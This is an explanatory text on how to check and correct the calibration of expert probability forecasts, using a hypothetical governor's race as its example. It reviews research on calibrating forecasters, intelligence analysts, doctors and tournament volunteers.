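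For one election and five experts, IDEA with a simple average is probably the best choice. The Classical Model is poorly suited to a yes-or-no event like this race, and an hour's discussion should be enough to find out whether the expert who said 80% knows something the others don't. If the same experts will forecast dozens of races, it is worth recording their answers and testing whether weights based on past results would have done better than equal ones.

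## How to check calibration

If an expert has forecast dozens of races, an analyst can check whether the events the expert put at 90% happened about 90% of the time. The arithmetic is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet, but the check requires more outcomes than elections usually provide.

### Drawing a calibration curve

The expert should write down each forecast, with the date and the exact question, before anyone knows the result. If the expert may revise forecasts during an election race, the analyst should decide in advance which version counts, such as the one in force 30 days before the vote. The record has to include every race the expert forecast, even those where the forecast looks bad afterwards.

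Once the outcomes are known, the analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and calculates the share of each group that came true. A calibration curve plots these shares against the stated probabilities, and a well-calibrated expert's points lie close to the diagonal. Psychologists use ten groups (0 to 10%, 10% to 20% and so on), according to *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*. With only a hundred or so forecasts, fewer groups are better, because each then contains enough outcomes for its share to be informative.

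Suppose the expert on Rivera has forecast 100 earlier races, each time giving the favourite either a 90% or a 60% chance of winning.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 4.2 points |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 6.9 points |

The standard error is roughly how far luck alone would move the observed share if the expert were perfectly calibrated and the races were independent. For n forecasts at probability p, it is

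√(p(1 − p) / n).

In the 90% group, the observed 80% is about 2.4 standard errors below the stated 90%. A perfectly calibrated expert would get 40 or fewer right only about 2.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. The standard error has to be calculated from the stated 90%, since we are testing whether the expert is calibrated. Calculating it from the observed 80% gives a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, which reduces the gap to 1.8 standard errors.

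The 60% group looks perfect, but with only 50 races the underlying rate could easily be from 46% to 72%. With ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated expert has nearly a 40% chance of being off by more than two standard errors in at least one of them.

### Splitting the Brier score

The expert's average Brier score over the 100 races is 0.205. The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), divided such scores into three parts:

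Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + outcome variance.

Let pₖ be the stated probability in group k, oₖ the share that came true, nₖ the number of forecasts in the group, N the total number and o the share that came true overall. Then

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − o)²

outcome variance = o(1 − o).

Favourites won 70 of the 100 races, so for this expert

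miscalibration = ½(0.90 − 0.80)² + ½(0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.005

discrimination = ½(0.80 − 0.70)² + ½(0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.010

outcome variance = 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21,

and 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.21 = 0.205. (The split is exact only when everyone in a group got the same number. If a group mixes forecasts of 85% and 95%, there is a small remainder.)

The outcome variance depends on the races, not the expert. It is the Brier score of someone who says 70% every time, which this expert beat by just 0.005. In a set of safe races where favourites win 95% of the time, saying 95% every time would score 0.0475, so it makes little sense to compare the Brier scores of people who forecast different races.

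Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. If the analyst replaces each 90% with 80%, the score for these races falls to 0.200. But Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that such statistical corrections cannot improve discrimination. Changing the percentages does not help the expert tell which of the fifty 90% favourites were going to lose.

The correction will probably work less well on new races, because luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated expert with these 100 forecasts an average miscalibration of 0.0033, which is most of the 0.005. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, for this kind of reason, the split overstates what recalibration can achieve. A cautious analyst might make only part of the correction. Treating the expert's stated 90% as equivalent to 50 earlier forecasts at 90%, of which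 45 came true, gives (45 + 40)/100, or 85%.

### How many outcomes it takes

An analyst can work out beforehand how many forecasts a test needs. Let p₀ be the stated probability and p₁ the true frequency. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time and detect a real difference 80% of the time, which requires about

n = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

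independent outcomes.

| Stated | True | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 42 |
| 60% | 70% | 180 |
| 60% | 65% | 740 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,000 |

Halving the error to be detected roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed. Calibration is especially hard to check for rare events, because an expert who says 1% when the true probability is 2% will see only about 20 of them in 1,000 tries.

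These outcomes must all come from forecasts with the same stated probability. If an expert gives a probability of about 60% in six governors' races every four years, collecting 180 such outcomes will take 120 years.

### Why elections are a poor test

Presidential forecasts are much harder to check. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compare a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time with a pundit who tosses a coin. (FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting site, had picked three of the previous four winners.) After one election, the forecaster is ahead with probability 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and behind with probability 12.5%. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

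Counting correct picks ignores how confident the forecasts were, so Grimmer and colleagues also used Brier scores. They imagined elections in which the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning. A forecaster who knows this would need 28 years to have a 95% chance of outscoring a rival who always says 50%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance against one who always says 85%. The second figure is less alarming than it sounds, because forecasting 85% instead of 89% adds only 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, and few people need to distinguish the two.

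Each presidential election also produces results in 50 states, but they are not 50 separate tests. If the polls overstate a candidate in one state, they have probably done so in others. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, ρ the correlation between any two states in the same election, N the number of states and T the number of elections. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

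σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states reduces only the first term. If ρ is 0.2, for example, 50 states give as much information as about 4.6 independent ones, and no number of states could give more than five would.

To test how much it helps to score forecasts state by state, Grimmer and colleagues simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made that model correct by construction. Even using state-level Brier scores, they needed 21 elections (84 years) to distinguish it reliably from *The Economist*'s forecast, and 14 elections (56 years) to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's own outdated forecast for 2016. They kept conditions the same across the simulated elections, so it would probably take longer with real ones.

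These results give strong reason to doubt anyone who claims to be the best presidential forecaster, but less reason to think that nobody can learn anything from an election, because a single result can count heavily against an extreme forecast. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) reports that on the morning of the election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 72% chance of winning, *The New York Times* 91%, *The Huffington Post* 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium 99%. Clinton's defeat was 28 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's, but only about three times as likely as under the *Times*'s, so it is much weaker evidence for preferring FiveThirtyEight to the *Times*.

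Vote shares also give more information than wins and losses. Suppose the expert's 65% for Rivera comes from a forecast of 51.3% of the vote with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If Rivera gets 49%, the forecast was fine. If Rivera gets 41%, it was off by three standard deviations and something was badly wrong. The Brier score is the same in both cases because Rivera loses either way. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) reports errors in the margin of victory alongside Brier scores. But finer outcomes do not always help. When Grimmer and colleagues scored predicted electoral votes, it took longer to tell the forecasts apart than with state Brier scores.

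The same study of pollster history bases its calibration curve for presidential races on forecasts made between July and November of each election year. Such curves can appear to rest on far more evidence than they do, because a hundred daily forecasts of one race share a single outcome and all miss if the favourite loses.

One can check calibration before the outcomes are known by looking at how an expert's forecasts change. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) notes that a forecast should equal the average forecast the expert expects to give later. An expert who gives Rivera a 65% chance of winning but confidently expects to say 70% after the debate should already say 70%. Large swings should therefore be rare. Suppose a calibrated forecast of 90% later falls to 10% or lower with probability h. Rivera loses in at least 90% of those cases,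 so 0.9h cannot exceed the original 10% chance of losing, and h is at most about 11%. An expert whose forecasts often swing that far is reacting too strongly to the news.

Forecasters could also pool different kinds of election to get more outcomes. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting congressional races is good evidence of skill at forecasting presidential ones, because presidential elections pose problems of their own. For the expert on Rivera, other governors' races are a closer match, and there are more of them.

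### Good calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without any discrimination, like the expert who gave the incumbent 65% in all twenty races. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid mentions someone who always gives the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain.

Even forecasts that vary from day to day can be well calibrated without reflecting any knowledge of the weather. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent that can choose the weather to make the forecasts miscalibrated. Nature can defeat any fixed forecasting rule, for instance by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can bring the stated and observed frequencies as close together as desired, whatever the weather, as long as Nature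 cannot see the random choice in advance.

For each probability on a scale, such as every multiple of 10%, a forecaster can track the gap between the number of wet days and the number expected. Suppose there have been three more wet days than expected when the forecast was 60%, and three fewer when it was 70%. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70% for tomorrow. If it rains, either the 60% gap grows by 0.4 or the 70% gap shrinks by 0.3. If it stays dry, either the 60% gap shrinks by 0.6 or the 70% gap grows by 0.7. In both cases the total gap grows by only 0.05 on average, so the gaps stay small compared with the number of days. A finer scale makes them smaller still.

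This method needs a long series with feedback after each forecast, so twenty governors' races would not be enough, and nobody suspects political scientists of using it. But a forecaster can easily produce a good calibration curve within a few elections by always giving the base rate. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score, not calibration alone. They also show that someone can correct another forecaster's calibration as the outcomes arrive, without losing the information in how that forecaster sorts the cases. Roughly, each time the forecaster says 90%, the corrected forecast is the share of earlier 90% forecasts that came true.

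### The Bayesian who expects to be calibrated

Dawid's main result is a proof that forecasters who always update by the rules of probability must be certain of their own long-run calibration. For example, a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and then learns whether it rained. An analyst selects days by any rule that uses only information available before each day's weather, such as "all the days with a forecast near 70%". If the set of selected days keeps growing, the forecaster must be certain that the share of wet days and the average forecast in that set will eventually agree.

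The reason is that the forecaster expects an average error of zero each day, whatever has happened so far. A 70% forecast is 0.3 too low if it rains and 0.7 too high if it does not, and

0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

Over a long series, the forecaster expects these errors to average out.

Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's highest temperature, and over many days 80% of the temperatures turn out higher. Anyone else would conclude that the medians are too low. But the forecaster already knew about the earlier misses when giving each day a 50% chance of exceeding its median, and so must attribute the whole run to luck. Changing the next forecast because of the bad record would contradict the forecaster's own probabilities. Dawid concluded that people should treat their probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and revise them if they keep failing, even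 though this breaks the rules of probability.

In a comment published with the paper, Joseph Kadane found the theorem less troubling. He pointed out that to have such probabilities, a person would need to anticipate every future discovery about the weather and decide how to react to it, which nobody can do. He also pointed out that no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a belief about an infinite run.

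Dawid had wondered whether some coherent way of forecasting might be safe from miscalibration altogether. Oakes (1985) showed that none is. Whatever the method, there is a possible world that defeats it, for example one where the chance of rain is 30% whenever the forecast is 70%. (The forecasters in Foster and Vohra's proof escape this by randomising.)

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. But Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, imagine a lawyer who tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, when only 75% of the lawyer's 99% predictions come true. The client has good reason to be upset, even if the lawyer's beliefs are consistent.

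The theorem also requires feedback between forecasts. An expert who forecasts ten governors' races on the same night gets no feedback until all ten are over, and can believe without contradiction that a single polling error might distort all ten forecasts.

### Random error that looks like overconfidence

A poor calibration curve can be misleading too. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, noticed that two lines of research seemed to contradict each other, because people looked overconfident when researchers grouped events by stated probability but underconfident when they grouped them by objective probability. Random error in the judgments can produce both patterns at once.

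Suppose an expert has perfectly calibrated private judgments about 300 races, with 100 each at 50%, 70% and 90%, but reports them with some random error. The expert reports 70% for 30 of the races judged at 90% and for 30 of those judged at 50%. Of the races judged at 70%, the expert reports 50% for 30 and 90% for another 30.

| Stated probability | Came true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 56% |
| 70% | 70% |
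| 90% | 84% |

The expert looks overconfident at 90% because 30 of the 100 races given that answer had a true chance of 70%. Yet the expert looks underconfident on the races with a true chance of 90%, because the answers for those races averaged 84%.

Brenner and colleagues reply that average confidence minus the overall share correct does not depend on how the data are grouped. In this example both are 70%, so there is no overconfidence. In their study, 39 students used short personality profiles to predict how other students had answered a personality questionnaire. Average confidence was 72.1% and average accuracy was 59.6%, a gap too large to attribute to the choice of graph. The students were about as overconfident when estimating what percentage of people with a profile gave a particular answer as when predicting one person's answer.

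The same measure weakens the evidence against the expert with 100 races. The average forecast was 75% and 70% came true, a gap of five points, or only 1.2 standard errors. Asking the expert the same questions again would show how much the answers vary. It may not matter much to the client whether the cause is random error or overconfidence, because a stated 90% should be read as a lower probability either way. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because averaging several answers from the same expert reduces random error but not a constant bias.

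### Tricky questions

Psychologists found much of the evidence for overconfidence by asking general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that this overconfidence often resulted from the choice of questions. For example, almost everyone asked whether New York or Rome is farther north wrongly picks New York. Quiz writers like such questions because the answers are surprising.

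One theory is that people who don't know an answer rely on cues that usually work. In West Germany, a city with a team in the top football division was larger than a city without one in 91% of comparisons. Someone who uses this cue and states 91% confidence will be well calibrated on random pairs of cities, but overconfident if the questioner has picked pairs for which the cue fails.

To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students' average confidence was 66.7%, but they got 52.9% right, an overconfidence of 13.8 points. The second set used 25 cities drawn at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 people, and asked which was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. Overconfidence practically disappeared on this set. The students also seemed to know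 that the general-knowledge quiz was hard, because when asked afterwards how many of the 50 questions they had answered correctly, they underestimated by only about one on average.

However, the city questions were also easier, and people tend to be less overconfident on easy questions. Brenner and colleagues point to 25 sets of results from randomly chosen questions. People were overconfident by an average of seven points in all five sets where they got 65% or fewer right, and underconfident by an average of five points in all four where they got more than 78% right. So random selection did not remove overconfidence on hard questions.

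Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, answered with a larger review of 130 sets of results.

| | Selected questions (95 sets) | Random questions (35 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

To control for difficulty, the comparison used hard sets of selected and random questions (under 70% correct) with the same share of correct answers. Overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the random ones. Selection therefore seems to matter apart from difficulty, but the 5 points of overconfidence on random questions still need an explanation.

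Part of the effect may come from the answer scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who is guessing should say 50%, and random error can only push that answer up. Random error therefore raises average confidence on a set of very hard questions, so it can also affect Brenner and colleagues' measure. On very easy questions, errors can only push answers down, so people look underconfident.

The link between difficulty and overconfidence also arises partly because the same answers are used to measure both. If bad luck lowers the share of correct answers on a set of questions, the set looks harder and overconfidence looks greater, because the overconfidence score subtracts that share. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues corrected their own laboratory's data for both problems,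 the difference in overconfidence between very hard questions (50% correct) and very easy ones (100% correct) fell from about 31 points to 10 and was no longer statistically reliable. They warn that each correction relies on assumptions and that errors may build up when the corrections are combined.

Their review covers two-choice questions about general knowledge, so it does not show that people are free of overconfidence in other tasks. Juslin and colleagues accept that people are more overconfident when they give ranges for quantities. Moore and Healy likewise found that excessive certainty about one's beliefs is more persistent than overestimating one's performance or rank among other people.

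If an analyst tests an expert on the governors' races that people still talk about, the list will contain too many upsets, and a well-calibrated expert will look overconfident. As with base rates, the analyst should instead count every race over a fixed period. If most of those races were easy to call, the analyst should report the close ones separately, using polls taken before the vote, not the results, to decide which were close.

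## How well calibrated experts have been

Weather forecasters can soon find out whether they are well calibrated, because they forecast rain every day and quickly learn whether it fell, whereas checking an expert on governors' races may take decades. The forecasters in Brier's 1950 series were overconfident when they thought rain was likely, but by the 1970s their successors were doing much better. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) summarised experimental and routine American forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures.

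The temperature forecasts are notable because people usually do badly at giving ranges for quantities. In the experiment reported in Murphy and Winkler (1974), *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting*, four forecasters in Denver gave a range for the day's high or low and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. An expert judging Rivera's share of the vote has the same kind of task, but may get to practise it only once every four years.

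Doctors also see many similar cases, but their record is more mixed. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009) studied doctors at an outpatient clinic treating patients for possible pneumonia. The doctors' main problem was that their probabilities were generally too high. They could still tell likelier cases from less likely ones. They recognised which symptoms were better predictors, both when present and when absent, and seemed to use the base rate correctly.

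The doctors may have done this because missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. A doctor who thinks so may let that affect the probability they give. A client who needs the probability should ask for it separately from the decision to treat.

### Political experts and intelligence analysts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 political experts who gave about 82,000 probabilities over nearly two decades. They were persistently overconfident. People forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those who claimed to be experts in the subject, and the better statistical models beat everyone.

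Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found almost the opposite among intelligence analysts. They collected 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from reports that a Canadian government unit wrote between 2005 and 2011, and had subject experts work out what had happened. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score splits up as

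0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.240 (outcome variance) = 0.074.

Discrimination accounted for 76% of the outcome variance, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study. The analysts' main fault was caution, since their probabilities were on average nearly eight points too close to 50%. They were more cautious about hard questions and about questions that mattered more to policy makers. People usually look overconfident on hard questions, so the analysts may have been hedging on purpose when a mistake would have been serious. Even so, they gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%.

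The analysts could not have done well by calling everything unlikely, because the outcome variance of 0.240 implies that the events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time. Some of their forecasts may still have been easy. One gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months, and most newspaper readers could probably have said something similar. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main explanation.

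The excluded forecasts are another possible problem. Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, and about 16% of all forecasts because they used words like "could" or "might" instead of a number. Giving partial scores to the forecasts with unclear outcomes raised the average Brier score to 0.090, and counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097, but both scores are still good.

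Other studies of intelligence work found worse calibration. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, describes Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American intelligence judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgments were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018), Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner examined 99 forecasts by American analysts. These were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall.

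Friedman's own survey is much larger. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries made 63,130 judgments. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they could have got by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

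Analysts and officials in the same line of work did different tasks, which may explain why the analysts were too cautious and the officials so overconfident. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The analysts were writing reports on subjects they covered for a living. Friedman therefore treats the officials' survey as a measure of intuition rather than finished analysis.

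The choice of questions may also have mattered, because survey writers, like quiz writers, may favour facts that surprise people. Friedman found the same overconfidence in the questions about the future and in almost every subset of the survey, so a few trick questions probably don't explain it. But the questions may still not have been a fair sample of what officials need to judge at work.

### The Good Judgment Project

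The best evidence that ordinary people can give well-calibrated political forecasts comes from a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. One of the competing research teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers to forecast events such as who would become the next pope. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of these forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely and were right 63.3% of the time.

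The half a million forecasts cover only 344 outcomes. Even if the outcomes were independent, the measured accuracy could have a standard error of up to about 2.6 points, so the gap of 2.1 points might be due to chance. The volunteers did worse near the top of the scale. Events they put at 95% happened 90% of the time, while those they called certain happened only 84% of the time. Chance can't explain the 84% figure, because an event with a 100% probability always happens.

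Friedman compares the officials with the volunteers and with 775 people recruited online who took one of the officials' surveys. For the volunteers, Friedman uses an earlier analysis of the project that found more overconfidence.

| Group | Came true when they said 80% | Came true when they said 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | 75% | 85% |
| Security officials | 55% | 62% |
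| People recruited online | 55% | 55% |

The volunteers could choose which questions to answer and revise their forecasts whenever they liked, and most spent several hours a week on research. Because of these advantages, the table doesn't show that they would have beaten the officials at the same task.

Moore and colleagues found that volunteer forecasters' ratings of their own expertise had little to do with their calibration or accuracy. In the second year, volunteers placed themselves in one of five equal groups, from 1 for the least expert to 5 for the most. The average should have been 3 but was 2.44, so they underrated themselves relative to other forecasters, even though they slightly overrated their chance of being right.

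Tests of knowledge were more useful. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* followed 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Some forecasters were consistently better than others, and those with more political knowledge, greater cognitive ability and more open minds tended to do better. For the Rivera race, a short quiz on state politics would probably reveal more than asking experts how well they know the state.

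### Ranges for quantities

Experts are much less well calibrated when they give ranges. In a 2017 review of selected expert judgement studies, the statistician Kevin Wilson found that ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 52% of the time. The Australian defence experts did even worse in their first round.

If experts' 95% ranges contain only 52% of the answers, the ranges should be nearly three times as wide. This assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution around the expert's best estimate. A 95% range should then extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of that estimate, but one that contains 52% of the answers extends only about 0.71. An expert who is 95% sure that Rivera will get between 48% and 54% of the vote would need to widen the range to about 43% to 59%.

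That correction is too large to apply without evidence about the particular expert. Experts in these studies often estimate quantities that nobody has measured well, whereas most governors' races finish within a fairly narrow range. The finding is still a good reason to compare an expert's range with the errors of similar past forecasts.

### Election forecasters

Election pundits are hard to place among these groups because they seldom give numbers. A pundit who says that Governor Rivera "has the edge" can claim to have been right if Rivera wins and not badly wrong if Rivera loses. The closest large record of numerical election forecasts is probably the Good Judgment Project's, which included questions on elections such as Taiwan's 2012 presidential race. But its volunteers knew they would be scored, so their results may not show how well calibrated pundits are.

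The students Heath and Tversky tested were overconfident even in the field they knew best, but they were amateurs, and some of their predictions were about football.

Statistical models at least produce numbers that people can check. The four forecasts of Hillary Clinton's chances in 2016 differed widely, although the forecasters had access to much the same polls. Much of the difference must have come from how they used the polls and how wrong they thought the polls could be. An expert who relies on polls has to make the same judgments, with or without a formula.

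Just before the 2024 election, the best-known models put Donald Trump's chance of winning at about 50%, while the large betting markets put it at around 60%. Trump won, so a 60% forecast earned a Brier score of 0.16 and a 50% forecast earned 0.25, where lower is better. Had Kamala Harris won, the markets would have scored 0.36 and the models still 0.25. Trump's victory is very weak evidence that the markets' forecast was better, because it was only 1.2 times as likely under their figure as under the models'. It would take 17 such elections in a row, each won by the markets' favorite, to raise that ratio above 20.

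Markets and models are not fully independent either. Traders read the models, so a price may reflect everything in a model plus whatever else traders know or wrongly believe. Panels of pundits have a similar problem if they have all read the same misleading poll.

If a pundit with no track record gives Rivera a 90% chance, the analyst has little idea how much to discount it. The volunteers' record suggests a chance above 80%, and the officials' survey suggests one below 60%. Neither group closely resembles the pundit, so it makes sense to start from the base rate for governors like Rivera and ask what evidence the pundit has for going so much higher.

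### What the good records have in common

Weather forecasters are well calibrated, perhaps because they judge similar cases again and again and quickly learn whether they were right. The table shows how far this explanation fits the other groups.

| Group | Feedback on accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Outcome within a day or so | Reliable |
| Good Judgment Project volunteers | Scores whenever a question closed, after 114 days on average | Slightly overconfident |
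| Doctors judging pneumonia | Blurred by treatment | Probabilities too high |
| Tetlock's political experts | Little that was prompt or clear | Overconfident |
| Security officials | None until the survey ended | Very overconfident |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Probably little, since agencies seldom keep score | Underconfident |

The doctors' feedback is less useful than it appears. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors are unlikely to question their forecasts when patients recover, even if the forecasts were wrong. If a patient takes antibiotics and feels better, the recovery will seem to confirm a diagnosis of pneumonia, whether or not the patient had it.

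The intelligence analysts don't fit the pattern, since they did well without being routinely scored. Perhaps they were careful because policy makers would read their reports and might blame them for mistakes. Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, so they may have learned something from experience even without scores. But people who were already better at forecasting may have been more likely to stay and be promoted.

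Moore and colleagues found that the volunteers' calibration improved between the start and the end of a tournament year, but that those with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one. Perhaps they had quickly learned all they could from their regular scores.

The effect of incentives is hard to judge because the volunteers and Tetlock's experts also differed in training, practice and feedback, and the effects of these can't be separated. The volunteers received at most $250 a year for taking part, plus a $100 bonus for returning, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards ranked them by Brier score, so they had some pride at stake, whereas Tetlock's experts had no such reward for accuracy.

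Distant events are harder to predict, but this need not harm calibration if people lower their confidence to match. The volunteers mostly did, and their confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, though confidence was always slightly too high. The exceptions were people who gave extreme probabilities soon after a question opened, and these forecasts were especially unreliable. An expert who gives Rivera a 95% chance a year before the vote is therefore more worrying than one who says 65%. Among the Canadian analysts, forecasts for the next six months were no better calibrated than forecasts for six months to a year ahead.

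### Training

The effect of training is easier to isolate than differences between professions. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. Trainees were advised to look for comparable past cases, average several opinions, use statistical models where possible, and watch for common biases, including overconfidence. They also took a practice test and saw how their confidence compared with their results.

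| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

The training reduced overconfidence mainly by making people less sure, while working in teams reduced it mainly by making them more accurate. The groups forecast the same events, so luck in how the events turned out cannot easily explain the differences between them. The training took only an hour, and its benefit lasted through the year.

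Friedman had a random group of officials spend about two minutes reading that earlier officials had been overconfident and looking at a graph of those officials' results. The group's average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not see the information. The improvement was real, but 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they could have got by answering 50% every time.

The officials cannot have learned much about world politics from two minutes of reading. They probably just moved their answers towards 50%, which improved their calibration but would have made the Canadian analysts' worse. Anyone eliciting probabilities should therefore find out which way an expert errs before offering any training.

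Longer training has given similar results. For *Training for calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with feedback on calibration after every session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and the benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before the training. Because the benefit carries over only partly, an expert who has practised on trivia questions may still be overconfident about Rivera, and would probably do better to practise on old governors' races.

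The kind of feedback matters too. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) cites earlier experiments in which neither learning the answer after each question nor being paid by a scoring rule improved calibration. It tests whether people can instead learn by seeing an AI system express uncertainty. The researchers asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. The novices judged 100 cells, learning the answer after each, and then 100 more, seeing an AI system's opinion after each. They then judged 180 cells with no help.

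The AI system was right about 94% of the time, and every participant knew this. A third of the novices saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another third saw corrected probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The rest saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration component of its Brier score, which measures miscalibration, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, while the other two groups stayed at about 0.06. The square roots of these figures give the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, which fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

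The novices were right only about 70% of the time, but began by giving extreme answers to nearly half the cells. They had no reason to stop when the AI system was usually certain and usually right. They seem to have learned from the cautious version to be less sure in general, but not which cells were hard. The officials probably learned something similar in two minutes. The test came straight after the practice, so the improvement may not last, and nobody yet knows whether it would carry over to a subject like elections.

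### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An analyst can also leave the expert alone and adjust the answers. Mandel and Barnes used the formula

t = fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ],

where f is the original probability, t is the corrected one, and a is a number chosen to fit the record. This multiplies the log-odds by a, as in extremising, except that a can also be below 1, which pulls probabilities towards 50%.

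The best value for the analysts' forecasts was 2.2. With it, their typical distance from perfect calibration fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. But Mandel and Barnes chose this value using the same 1,514 forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

They also tried a simpler version that uses only the analysts' original scale. It changes 75% to 90%, for example, and works almost as well, with a typical distance of 4.6 points. However, it also changes 90% to 100%. That may do little harm to an average score, but a policy maker would take 100% to mean that nothing can go wrong, and the volunteers' record shows how often supposedly certain events fail to happen. A sensible analyst would go no higher than about 97%.

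The right correction depends heavily on the expert, so using one derived from another group can be much worse than using none. If the expert on Rivera were as cautious as the Canadian analysts, a stated 65% would become 80%. Friedman's results for statements that officials put at 10% and 90% imply that *a* is about a quarter, which would turn the same 65% into 54%.

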